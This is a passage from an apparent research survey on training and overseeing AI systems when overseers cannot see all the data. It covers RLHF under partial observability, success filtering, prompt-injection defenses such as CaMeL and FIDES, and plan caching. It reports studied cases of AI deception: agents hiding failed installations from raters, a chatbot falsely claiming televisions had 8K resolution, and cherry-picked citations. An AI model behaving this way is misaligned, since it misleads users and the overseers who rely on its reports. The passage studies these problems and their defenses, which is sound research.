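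When the clerk writes a rule to delete all drafts, by contrast, she never finds out what is in them. A network trained on her deletions would learn only to delete. To teach it to search, she would have to be able to open files. She might open any draft with an unusual name and look for a signature before deciding whether to delete it. A network that copied those steps could open file #4127, find the signature and keep the agreement. The blindfold experiments are therefore good evidence for interfaces that let people reveal hidden data when they need it, but much weaker evidence for interfaces that keep it hidden throughout.

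Searching also depends on feedback. A peg at the wrong angle doesn't go in, so the operator knows to keep turning it, but deleting the wrong file produces no such signal.

In *RoboQuest*, Liu, Majumder and colleagues (2026) built ten simulated kitchen tasks in which a robot has to find something out, such as which cupboard contains an object or what is written under a mug. They wrote programs that demonstrated the tasks. These programs had access to the answers but opened cupboards and lifted mugs as if they didn't, because going straight to the answer would not teach a robot to explore. They then trained π0.5, an existing robot-control network, on 5,000 of these demonstrations. It succeeded in one of 50 attempts at the easiest task and in none at the other nine.

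π0.5 had no memory of earlier observations, so it couldn't keep track of which cupboards it had already opened. The test kitchens also differed from the ones in training, and Liu and colleagues think that both problems contributed. Zisselman and colleagues gave all their networks a memory for this reason. But memory has its own risks. *BPP* (2026), which studies robots with long memories, notes that adding past observations often makes cloned policies worse, because it gives them more misleading patterns to learn.

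### Features the expert never used

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explain the problem with a car. One network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. This predicts the recorded braking very well, but on the road the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A second network trains on the same images with the dashboard covered, and it learns to watch for pedestrians.

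Causal confusion means mistaking something that merely accompanies the expert's action for its cause. De Haan and colleagues produced it in several simple games by displaying the player's previous action on the screen. In Pong, the network with this information predicted the expert's moves better on recordings it hadn't trained on, but it played worse. They also cite a simulated driving experiment in which a network that could see the car's recent path predicted the driver's actions better but had about twice as many collisions. Comparing cloned policies on new recordings from the same expert can therefore make the worse one look better.

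Hiding content from the expert ensures that it didn't influence her, but doesn't stop the learner from relying on it. The content is still in the recordings and may happen to correlate with her actions. Suppose a clerk deletes everything in the Drafts folder without opening it, and most of those files have the word "draft" at the top. A network trained on the full text may learn to delete any file with that word. It would then delete a final contract in the Closed folder if someone had forgotten to remove the heading, though the clerk would have archived that contract whether or not she had read it.

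One possible reason the maze networks did not memorize each level by its colors and layout is that masked players take different wrong turns. If twenty people wander through the same maze in different ways, the last few steps are a better guide to the next move than the maze's appearance. Players who can see the cheese tend to take the same route, which makes memorizing easy. Zisselman and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also gave every learner the full view, so we don't know whether masking the learner as well would have helped or hurt.

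In robotics, a learner often relies on irrelevant details of the scene. *TransMASK* (Parekh, Culbertson and Losey, 2026) gives the example of someone who teaches a robot to pick up a green block on a wooden table. She pays attention only to the block, the target and the robot's arm, but the camera also records the table and the background, so the robot may fail at the same task on a marble table. More recordings would help only if they included other tables. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) makes the more general point that extra data reduces shortcuts only if it adds the relevant variation.

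Parekh and colleagues train a mask along with the policy. The robot's observations form a list of numbers, s. The mask is a matrix, M, that can enlarge some features and shrink others, and the policy receives Ms instead of s. During training, features that help to predict the person's actions get more weight, and the rest shrink toward zero. In tests with changed scenes, success was about 9% higher than with other ways of picking out relevant features. But the mask also learns from correlations, so it would probably give a lot of weight to a brake light, which predicts braking well.

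de Haan and colleagues used a more direct test. They trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs switched off, and looked for situations in which different subsets led to different actions. They then asked the expert what to do in those situations, or let the network act and compared the results. This needed far fewer questions than DAgger, a common method that repeatedly asks the expert about situations the learner gets into. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still calls causal confusion "a standing hazard of imitation learning". It points out that each known form has needed its own remedy unless developers could afford to keep asking the expert.

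Robotics researchers usually have to guess which features a person paid attention to. With pointers, a developer can use the trace to remove whatever the clerk didn't see, so the network can't learn to react to a heading that was hidden from her. On new files, the network would have to work through the same interface and open a file before using its text.

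## Selecting or rewarding successful results

Zisselman and colleagues discarded the games in which a player failed. Developers often do this so that a network doesn't copy failures, but it can reintroduce hidden content into a policy, even though the overseer never saw that content.

Suppose the overseer sees context c and takes action a while content d stays hidden, so that P(a | c, d) = P(a | c). If a developer keeps only the successful attempts, Bayes' rule gives

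P(a | c, d, success) = P(a | c, d) × P(success | a, c, d) / P(success | c, d).

The denominator is the same for every action, so

P(a | c, d, success) ∝ P(a | c) × P(success | a, c, d).

The overseer chooses action a with probability P(a | c), which does not depend on the hidden content d. But the action's chance of success, P(success | a, c, d), usually does depend on d, so selecting for success lets the hidden content affect which of her actions stay in the data. This effect is absent only if d changes the chance of success by the same factor for every action.

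### Two doors

An overseer has to open one of two doors. A prize is behind the left door 70% of the time, but she doesn't know this and picks each door equally often. In 1,000 attempts, we would expect the following:

| | Prize on the left | Prize on the right |
|---|---|---|
| She goes left | 350 successes | 150 failures |
| She goes right | 350 failures | 150 successes |

A network trained on all 1,000 attempts learns to pick each door half the time, even if it can see the prize. If the developer keeps only the 500 successes, 350 of them go left. A network that can't see the prize then goes left 70% of the time and wins 58% of its games (0.7² + 0.3²). That beats guessing, but always going left would win 70%.

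The overseer was only guessing, but in every remaining example she picked the door with the prize. A network that can see the prize therefore learns to go straight to it and wins every game.

The developer can also repeat the process by having the network that can't see the prize make new attempts and train on its own successes. It then goes left 84% of the time after the second round and 93% after the third, gradually approaching the best policy given what it can see.

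### When the filter defeats the purpose

In a maze, this is usually welcome. The mask is there to make the player search, and a network that can see the cheese does nothing wrong by using its location. But a very strict filter could undo the benefit of the mask. If a developer kept only the fastest games, most would come from players who happened to take the right turns, and their routes would look much like those of players who could see the whole maze.

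The filter does more harm when the overseer must not use the hidden content. Suppose the clerk refers housing applicants either to private landlords or to the council's waiting list. Her screen hides their nationality, and she sends half of the citizens and half of the foreigners to each. The developer keeps the cases in which the applicant found a home within three months. Private landlords house 60% of the citizens referred to them but only 20% of the foreigners, while 40% of both groups find a home through the waiting list.

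Among the successful cases, 60% of the citizens went to private landlords (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4)), compared with 33% of the foreigners (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4)). A network given nationality as an input will learn to treat the two groups differently. The clerk treated them the same, so the difference comes entirely from the landlords.

If the developer hides nationality from the network as well, and the groups are equally large, the network goes back to sending half of the applicants to each. But it might still infer nationality from a name or a previous address. Removing everything the clerk didn't see would prevent this, and so would training on the failures as well as the successes.

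### Lucky results

Selecting successes can also teach a network to rely on luck. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) describe an agent with a safe action that always pays 1 and two gambles. One of the gambles pays 1 half the time but has an average payoff of −2.5. The training data contains each action equally often. Of the attempts that paid exactly 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third won that gamble. A network that copies these attempts will take the gamble a third of the time and get −0.17 on average (2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5). More data doesn't help, because the examples it copies never include attempts that lost the gamble.

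Paster and colleagues proved that a network that copies the attempts with a certain result will consistently achieve that result if and only if selecting those attempts doesn't change the odds of what the environment does next. The two-door filter breaks this condition for a network that can't see the prize, because the prize is always behind the chosen door in the selected examples but not in the actual game.

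Their solution, ESPER, groups similar attempts and uses each group's average result. One network assigns the groups, and a second tries to predict chance events from them. Training penalizes the first network whenever its groups help the second, so that it doesn't put lucky attempts in a group of their own. Wins and losses from the same gamble should therefore end up in the same group, giving the gamble its true value of −2.5.

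ESPER learned to take the safe action every time. In a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, it won 81% of games, while a network that selected on individual results won 57%. Giving that network 20 times as much data made no difference. However, ESPER depends on a reasonably good model of the environment, and its training can be sensitive to settings.

Luck would be a problem for the clerk too. Suppose her office counts a deletion as successful if nobody complains within a year. Deleting a signed agreement would usually pass this test, since most agreements aren't needed in any given year. Filtering by this test would therefore keep most of her mistakes.

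### From selecting to rewarding

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes keeping only the highest-scoring demonstrations as a simple way to do reinforcement learning with supervised learning. Language models often learn from their own outputs in a similar way, and *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) lists STaR, ReST and ReST-EM as examples.

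*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) derives the connection. Let π_ref be the policy that made the attempts, π the policy in training, and S a variable that is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The success rate of π is

J(π) = E_ref[S × π / π_ref],

where E_ref is the average over the recorded attempts. Since u ≥ 1 + log u for any positive number u,

J(π) ≥ E_ref[S × (1 + log(π / π_ref))].

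Training can change only one part of the right side, E_ref[S × log π], and maximizing it is behavioral cloning on the successes alone. Cloning successes therefore raises a lower limit on the success rate, but the policy with the highest lower limit may not have the highest success rate. For the network that can't see the prize, the lower limit is highest when it picks left 70% of the time, while the success rate is highest when it always picks left.

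All of these methods need a judge, human or automated, to decide what counts as a success. If the judge sees only the context and the action, the hidden content can't affect the verdict directly. But a policy that sees more than the judge may learn to make bad results look good.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Many language models learn through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of results, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the policy learns to get high scores from the reward model. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes what happens when the policy sees everything and the human rater doesn't.

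Write s for everything that happened, G(s) for its true value to the rater and o for what she can see. She forms a belief B(s′ | o) about what might have happened and rates the result by its expected value:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) × G(s′), summed over every s′ she considers possible.

If the overseer compares results o₁ and o₂ with expected values g₁ and g₂, she prefers o₁ with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β(g₁ − g₂))), where β measures how consistent her choices are. With enough comparisons, RLHF learns G_obs instead of G. It then trains the policy to maximize J_obs, the average of G_obs, when it should maximize J, the average of G.

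In one of their examples, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package that needs them. The rater sees only a log. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point to her, and installing CUDA successfully is worth another 10. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5 points, and hiding the error message subtracts 1 more. If the log shows only the driver installation, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have tried to install CUDA and hidden the failure.

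The table compares a case where CUDA has a 50% chance of installing and the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at 50% with one where these figures are 10% and 90%:

| What the agent does | True value (50%, 50%) | Apparent value (50%, 50%) | True value (10%, 90%) | Apparent value (10%, 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
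| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors. Hiding a failure looks better to the rater than admitting it whenever she thinks the probability of a hidden failure is below 5/6 (about 83%).

In the second case, the overseer is suspicious enough that the agent logs its errors. But it should have stopped after installing the drivers, since installing CUDA will probably fail. It tries anyway because she would take a short log as a sign of a hidden failure, which she considers worse than a visible one.

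Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation. Compared with the best policy, the agent makes the rater overestimate its results more, and its apparent value is higher. They call the second problem overjustification. The agent makes the rater underestimate its results less than the best policy would, but its true value is lower. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work she did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

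"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if what the rater sees depends only on what happened, and RLHF chooses a policy that isn't truly optimal over one that is, then the rater must overestimate the chosen policy more on average than the optimal one, underestimate it less, or both. This is because a policy's apparent value equals its true value plus the rater's average overestimation minus their average underestimation. If the chosen policy has a higher apparent value but a lower true value, at least one of these errors must account for the difference.

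Rewarding an uninformed overseer's approval creates problems beyond those of imitating her. A network that copies the clerk's actions from the folder tree may delete the signed agreement in Drafts because she would have. An agent rewarded for her approval has a reason to change the tree itself. If it can read the files and she can't, it might put every difficult document in a folder called Closed to make the tree look tidy, and each of her ratings could still be reasonable given what she sees.

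### Correcting for what the rater can't see

If developers know what the rater believes, they can account for those beliefs when learning from her ratings. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. The method found the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, though they attributed one of the three to luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden a failure, so the ratings can't show how the rater values the two cases separately.

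*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) suggests a more practical way to describe these beliefs. Writing down a probability for every possible sequence of events is unrealistic, so the paper describes beliefs by features such as "grasped". This example comes from an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand sometimes got good ratings for hovering in front of a ball, because on video it seemed to be holding it. If developers knew that the rater believed the hand had grasped the ball, they could credit the good rating to grasping rather than hovering. The paper gives conditions under which the ratings, combined with this description of beliefs, determine the rater's values, but it is purely theoretical.

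Another option is to show raters the consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots that could see a table of product features hidden from the customer. With ordinary RLHF, customer satisfaction rose during training, but the actual value of the purchases fell until customers would have been better off buying nothing. One chatbot told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the options had 8K resolution, when neither did.

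Liang and colleagues then had a language model simulate what would happen after the purchase and showed the simulation to the rater before asking for a rating. The chatbot trained on these ratings now said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution, and its advice led to purchases with positive value on average. The raters in training were also language models, but human participants in a separate study got better results from the new chatbots too. With this method, the rater learns after the advice is given whether the television was suitable, without reading the table. This would be harder to do for the clerk, because someone would have to predict which deleted files the office will need years later.

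*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second model, a monitor, that reads the full record and looks for deception. A third model checks the monitor's accusations, and the agent loses reward when one is confirmed. In tests with small language models, this reduced deception and improved task performance, even when the monitor was weaker than the agent. The method works well if the only problem is that a person has too little time to read everything. But if the data is private or manipulative, the monitor reads what the developer wanted to keep out of the decision.

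### Judging answers by their sources

OpenAI deliberately limited its raters' job in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), an early system that answered questions by browsing the web. Raters compared pairs of answers, each with passages the model had quoted from web pages. They judged whether a reliable source or common knowledge supported each claim, and did not have to research whether the answer was true. In their overall rating, they gave the most weight to avoiding unsupported claims, then to answering the main question, and then to extra useful information, coherence and relevance.

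These rules made the raters' job more manageable, because checking a claim against a quotation is much easier than checking it against everything written on the subject. A comparison still took about ten minutes. Two raters agreed 73% of the time, about as often as a rater agreed with a researcher. Nakano and colleagues expected the rules to make ratings more accurate and more consistent.

However, the model chose which passages the raters saw, so it could earn a high rating by quoting a convincing page and leaving out a better one that disagreed. Nakano and colleagues recognized that their procedure rewarded this cherry-picking, and they saw early signs of it in the model's tendency to accept a question's assumptions. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, the model answered that the power of thought can make wishes come true. They also worried that citations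 would make users trust the model's mistakes. One remedy they suggested is to train models to find evidence both for and against a claim, so that no single model controls what the rater sees.

### Why use reinforcement learning anyway

Ought originally wanted to avoid rewarding results. In the 2018 talks, Andreas Stuhlmüller argued that developers who train a system only for success can't see or directly control how it makes decisions. If it imitated small steps of human reasoning instead, any bad outcome would have to come from a series of steps people endorsed. He thought this was far from a guarantee but a much better starting point.

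In a later list of changes to the talk, Stuhlmüller wrote that he would now describe the training of the fast network in terms of reinforcement learning instead of imitation, because "ultimately you probably need RL to be competitive". As in iterated amplification, this network learns to answer whole questions in one step. Even in Ought's original plan, it would have learned only from questions and answers, so it could have reached those answers in ways nobody endorsed.

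WebGPT provides some evidence that optimizing for approval helps. A version that only imitated human demonstrations lost 58% of comparisons to one that also had reinforcement learning, and 68% to a version that wrote 64 answers and submitted the one the reward model scored highest. This last version also beat the human demonstrators 56% of the time, which would be surprising for pure imitation.

Those raters all judged answers by their quoted sources, so some of the gain could come from more persuasive quotations. In a comparison less open to this objection, Nakano and colleagues removed the citations and asked new raters to check claims with a search engine. These raters preferred the model's answers to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time, though the Reddit answers were probably easier to beat than the demonstrators' answers.

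Training a reward model on people's comparisons and then using reinforcement learning usually works better than training a policy directly on the same comparisons. This is surprising because the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that the two methods give the same result under ideal conditions. Their experiments with models that summarize text gave the most support to the explanation that judging answers is often easier to learn than producing good ones. The reward model learns the easier task, and reinforcement learning then searches for answers that score highly.

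This advantage depends on what the judge can see. A rater can often recognize a good summary that she couldn't have written, if she has read the original. The clerk can recognize a tidy folder structure, but she can't tell whether a deletion was wise without opening files, so a reward model trained on her ratings won't learn to distinguish wise deletions from unwise ones.

Imitation can also reproduce the effects of reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) describes training a language model on all the answers that another copy had produced during reinforcement learning, in their original order. The new model improved almost exactly as the first had, although it received no rewards and copied wrong answers along with right ones. The later answers came from a better policy, so the effect of the rewards was already in the data. A developer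 who wants to keep hidden content out of a policy therefore has to check how the demonstrator learned, as well as whether anyone filtered the demonstrations.

A developer who rewards single steps can use rewards without letting the hidden content back in. The clerk would rate each proposed action from the same screen she uses for her own decisions. The network would see only that screen and try to get the best rating for its next action, so it would gain nothing by arranging what she sees later. It could do better than she does whenever she can recognize a good step that she wouldn't have thought of. But her ratings couldn't correct for anything the screen hides.

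## Language-model agents that plan without reading the data

Some language-model agents, which carry out requests using tools such as email, calendars and file storage, now plan without reading the data they handle. The model writes a plan in terms of named variables, and ordinary code or a second model processes what the variables contain. Because the planning model sees only the variables' names, their contents can't influence the plan.

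The main motive for this design is security. An ordinary agent reads emails and web pages in the same context as its user's instructions, so someone who plants text in a document may be able to change what the agent does, an attack called prompt injection. In 2023, Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between a privileged model, which makes the plan but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but can't use any tools. Debenedetti and colleagues developed this idea into CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

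### Sending a report to someone named in the notes

Suppose a user asks an agent to "send the report to the person named in the notes". CaMeL's planner receives this request and a description of each tool. It then writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a similar plan, which finds Bob's email address in a channel's messages and writes to him. For the report, the plan could have four steps:

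| Step in the plan | What happens when it runs | What the planner can see |
|---|---|---|
| Open the notes and call them "notes" | Code fetches the text | The name "notes" |
| Find the recipient's address in "notes" and call it "address" | The quarantined model reads the notes and returns an email address | The name "address" and the type of value it stands for |
| Open the report and call it "report" | Code fetches the file | The name "report" |
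| Email "report" to "address" | Code checks the security rules, fills in the values and sends the email | The instruction it wrote |

The planner writes all four steps before any of them runs, so it doesn't have the recipient's name. If the notes name two people, or nobody, a planner that could read them might ask the user what to do. CaMeL's planner has to include a branch for these cases in advance. The notes can determine which branch the program takes, but they can't add a new one.

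The quarantined model may still return the wrong address. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it, and code checks this record before every tool call. An office could use this check to block any email that would send a report to someone not allowed to read it. But if the quarantined model returns the address of a colleague who may read the report but isn't the person the user meant, the check won't stop the email.

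Software can check a complete plan before any of it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues convert each plan into a map of the paths it could take and test them against rules, such as getting approval before cutting a computer off from the network. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path and tries again. The map simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe plans.

Hidden content can still leak when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that an agent may paste a variable's contents into its request to a second agent, whose planner then reads the hidden text as part of its instructions. They prevented this by passing variables separately from the request and enforcing the separation in code.

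### Revealing a single bit

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that plans one step at a time. Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them along as a program runs, much like the labels Abadi and colleagues used for caching. In FIDES, the labels show whether data is trusted and who may read it.

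FIDES hides a tool's result from the planner only if the result's label is more restrictive than the label of the planner's current context. The planner may therefore receive the date of a bank transaction but get a variable in place of its description. It can open the variable with a tool called "inspect", but its context then counts as untrusted, and the security rules may block its next action.

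The planner can also request a much smaller reveal. Suppose a user wants the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting it finds to the calendar. The quarantined model reads the emails and outputs yes or no, and the planner opens only this answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model puts the date and participants in another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading it. The planner can see only two possible contexts after the question, so recording its decision in each would cover every possible set of emails.

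### Tasks that depend on the contents

Costa and colleagues define exactly which tasks a planner can do without looking. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences that solve a task when the data is d. The task is data independent if

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all possible data d,

which means that at least one sequence works whatever the data turns out to be. The actions may refer to variables, so emailing "report" to "address" counts as the same action for every recipient.

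They classified the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office, a travel service, a bank and the messaging app Slack. Their percentages correspond to 26 tasks that need only variables, 51 that also need a quarantined model to read something, and 20 that depend on the data. Only two of the 40 office tasks depend on the data, compared with seven of the 16 banking tasks and nine of the 21 Slack tasks. According to *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), an assistant that simply carries out its user's instructions would in most cases be only slightly less useful if it planned in advance. This claim fits the office tasks much better than the banking ones, many of which ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

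The table shows the percentage of tasks GPT-4o completed without any attacks or security rules:

| Planner | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| FIDES, which can open variables and query a quarantined model | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| Passes variables without opening them | 47.5 | 43.0 | 57.4 | 38.1 |

On average, FIDES completed 23.7 percentage points fewer tasks than the planner that read everything. With o1, an early reasoning model, the gap fell to 6.3 points. Much of GPT-4o's loss came from using the system badly. It often failed to query the quarantined model when it should have, or mixed up variable names.

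The comparison changes when the security rules are on, because an ordinary planner soon reads something untrusted and the rules then block many of its actions. With GPT-4o, the ordinary planner completed 42% of tasks on average, while FIDES completed 50%. The rules stopped every attack in the benchmark for both planners, so hiding data let the agent complete more tasks with the same level of protection.

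The planner completed some of the tasks by lucky guesses. One banking task asks the agent to change the user's password if there is a suspicious transaction. The planner could see amounts and dates, but the descriptions were in variables. It decided that one large payment looked suspicious and changed the password without opening the description. The guess was right, but the planner would also have changed the password if the payment had been legitimate, such as a deposit on a house.

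### More recent models and harder tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, in which a main agent assigns work to four specialists. CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Passing variables separately between agents lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models. Better planners therefore lose less, but 13 points is still a lot for an office that has no reason to distrust its own data.

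Most of the failures came from committing to a plan too early. An ordinary agent can add a step after reading a result, whereas CaMeL can only follow branches its planner has already written. The planner also has to write code for results it hasn't seen, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of each tool's output format.

In several cases, a specialist couldn't find data for the machine or dates in the request and returned data for something similar. The main plan continued unchanged. A planner that could read the reply might have noticed the wrong dates.

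Desktop software is harder still, because a planner can't know which windows or pop-ups will be on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes the whole plan in advance, including questions such as whether the browser is already open. A quarantined model answers these questions from screenshots as the plan runs. The average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. About half of each plan was fallbacks that didn't run.

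Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 of the benchmark's automatically checkable tasks when it could see the screen. When a planner that couldn't see the screen directed it, the system solved 31 of those 109 on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. The figure of 62 assumes that someone can tell which attempt worked. Foerster and colleagues consider dependence on data the main obstacle, and vague requests make it worse because the planner has to prepare for more starting points.

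They also tried a version based on FIDES, which calls the planner again at every step. It was about as successful, but it increased token use roughly 30-fold, compared with about 1.9-fold for the CaMeL version. Both versions can also protect privacy, because a company could send only the planning to a commercial model and have a local model read the screen.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a planner that gets only a handle to each untrusted value and must have the value endorsed before using it. In one example, the agent had to copy a software project's address, which contained a small typo, from a forum thread. The system compared the address with the version in the model's memory and detected the mismatch. Checks like this could catch some wrong values without showing them to the planner, but they wouldn't help with an address that is not in any model's memory,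 like the one in the notes.

### Turning finished plans into templates

The four-step plan for the report is already a template, since it works for other notes and reports. Most systems that reuse plans instead start with a plan from an agent that has seen at least some of the data, then remove the details.

*Agent Workflow Memory* (2024) applies this to agents that use websites. It records each task as an instruction followed by pairs of observations and actions, extracts common workflows from these records, and adds the workflows to the agent's memory as guidance. According to *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), the workflows come from successful attempts, and the agent retrieves the most relevant ones for each new task.

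The agent saw whole web pages, so a workflow may leave out the detail that made a step right. Selecting successful attempts also brings lucky choices into the workflows, as it does with demonstrations. But the agent still chooses each step, so it can depart from a workflow that doesn't fit.

*Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) gives up some of this flexibility. It turns successful traces into a program that runs on its own and calls a model only at the steps that need one. With fewer calls, a model has fewer chances to detect a problem. *MAGNET* (2026) also warns that application updates can make stored workflows outdated.

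In *Agentic Plan Caching*, Zhang, Wornow and colleagues (2025) use a design closer to pointers. A large model plans, and a small model called the actor reads the documents. In their example, a user wants Costco's 2019 working capital ratio (current assets divided by current liabilities). The planner, which never sees the financial report, requests the two figures from the actor, receives $23,485 million and $23,237 million, and calculates a ratio of 1.01.

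The system then removes the company, year and amounts from the plan and stores it under the keyword "working capital ratio". When someone asks for Best Buy's 2021 ratio, a small model adapts the plan, gets the new figures from the actor and answers 1.19, without using the large model.

Compared with always using the large planner, caching reduced costs by an average of 50.31% across the tests and kept 96.61% of the accuracy. On 200 questions about financial reports, the cost fell from $4.03 to $1.86 and accuracy fell from 91% to 85.5%. Always using the small planner without templates cost only $0.21 but was right 54% of the time. On GAIA, a benchmark of varied research tasks, caching reduced the cost from $69.02 to $16.27, and accuracy fell from 37.58% to 36.97%.

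Removing details helped with accuracy as well as reuse. When Zhang and colleagues gave the small planner the full record of an earlier task instead of a template, it answered only 72% of the financial questions correctly. They attribute this to small models' difficulty with long, unfiltered records.

The system normally reuses a plan only if the keywords match exactly. Zhang and colleagues also tried accepting similar keywords on the financial questions:

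| Required similarity of keywords | Questions that reused a plan | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 46% | $1.86 | 85.5% |
| Above 80% | 54% | $1.15 | 83.0% |
| Above 60% | 64% | $0.93 | 77.0% |

Going from exact matches to the loosest setting added 18 reused plans and 8.5 wrong answers per 100 questions. Halving the cost again may justify the extra errors in rough research, but probably not in a company's accounts. Even an exact match doesn't guarantee that the plan fits, because the keyword leaves out most of the question. Two users could both ask for a "working capital ratio" and define it differently.

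### Reusing whole answers

Semantic caching stores the final answer to each question instead of a plan. It converts questions into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when the questions have similar meanings. If a new question is close enough to an old one, the user gets the old answer.

This works for questions such as "What is the capital of France?", whose answer doesn't depend on a hidden document. But the questions about Costco and Best Buy have nearly the same wording, so a semantic cache might return 1.01 for both. Ought's table avoided this problem by storing actions instead of answers. Zhang and colleagues found that semantic caching often matched the wrong questions and lost a lot of accuracy.

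Reported cache error rates vary widely. *GPT Semantic Cache* (2024) reports that its cache found a match for up to 68.8% of questions, and over 97% of the matches were correct. At those rates, about 2% of all questions would get a wrong answer from the cache. In *MeanCache* (2024), the widely used GPTCache produced 233 wrong matches on 700 unique questions (33%), and the paper's own system produced 89 (13%). The two papers used different questions, and a cache does much better when many users ask the same thing.

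A stricter similarity threshold reduces wrong matches but also finds fewer correct ones. *A Generative Caching System for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends different thresholds for different types of content. Even a strict threshold can't ensure that two matched questions mean the same thing. *InstCache* (2024) tested GPTCache on real conversations, where GPTCache found matches for 22% of questions at a threshold of 0.9 and 17.68% at 0.95. *InstCache* then used another language model to compare the matched questions and concluded that users could still get misleading answers.

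*Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) notes that many caches still use a fixed threshold with no limit on errors. One exception, vCache, lets the operator set a maximum error rate and learns a separate rule for each stored answer. A threshold that keeps errors within the limit at first can let them exceed it later, when users start asking different questions. The paper's system therefore tracks its errors as it runs. When the cache has no match, the language model has to answer anyway, and the system uses that answer to adjust its threshold. This limits how many users get a wrong answer, but the system doesn't tell those users that the answer is wrong.

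### Database queries written without the values

People also write instructions for data they haven't seen when they query a database. A database's schema lists its tables and columns, such as a "members" table with columns for name, city and joining date. Someone who knows the schema can write a query without seeing any member's record.

Suppose a charity asks a language model how many members live in New York. The model writes a query that counts the rows where city = 'New York'. If the city is stored as "NY", the query correctly returns zero, and the charity concludes that it has no members there. A misspelled column name would have produced an error, but a query can validly search for a value that isn't in the column. The mistake is harder to spot if 40 rows contain "New York" and 300 contain "NY", because 40 is a plausible answer.

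*MaskSQL* (2025), which aims to protect private data, formalizes this setting. The model receives a question Q and a schema S, but none of the stored values, and produces a query

Y = f(Q, S).

Two databases with the same schema therefore get the same query, even if one stores "New York" and the other stores "NY". For a question about the total number of members, the same query is right for both. For the question about New York, a query that tests for only one spelling fails on one of the databases. A careful model could search for both spellings but might miss "N.Y.C." or a numerical code.

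Studies of systems that turn questions into database queries find that stored values matter, but don't isolate the effect of hiding those values. *DIVER* (2026) reports that existing models lose more than 10% in accuracy without expert-written notes explaining the database. These notes may explain the stored values, but they can also contain formulas and definitions, so the loss can't all be due to missing information about values.

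DIVER also shows that seeing a little of the data may not be enough. Systems that look up stored values have trouble with abbreviations and numbers, which may not resemble the words in the question. A system that retrieves one similar value may test for exactly that value when it should accept anything that starts the same way. For example, it could find "New York" and miss rows that say "New York City".

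In *AutoLink* (2025), an agent searches a large schema for the columns it needs and can run queries to explore the database. When the researchers removed its ability to explore, the share of cases in which it found all the right columns consistently fell. This is more direct evidence for letting a planner look at some of the data, although the test measures the choice of columns rather than mistakes such as writing "New York" where the data has "NY".

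The charity's model could avoid that mistake without seeing the members' records. It could request a list of the different values in the city column, which reveals no names. If even that is too sensitive, ordinary code could report whether "New York" occurs in the column. If it doesn't, the model should try other spellings. Finding a match would be less useful, because the report would be the same whether all the New York members were stored that way or only 40 of them.

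## Overseers who see only small fragments

The planning models in CaMeL and FIDES read the user's whole request but no untrusted data. Meta-execution, a scheme proposed by Christiano, also hides most of the request from each person involved. A large group of people decides what to do, and each sees only a few words of the situation.

### Choosing an action in a hidden context

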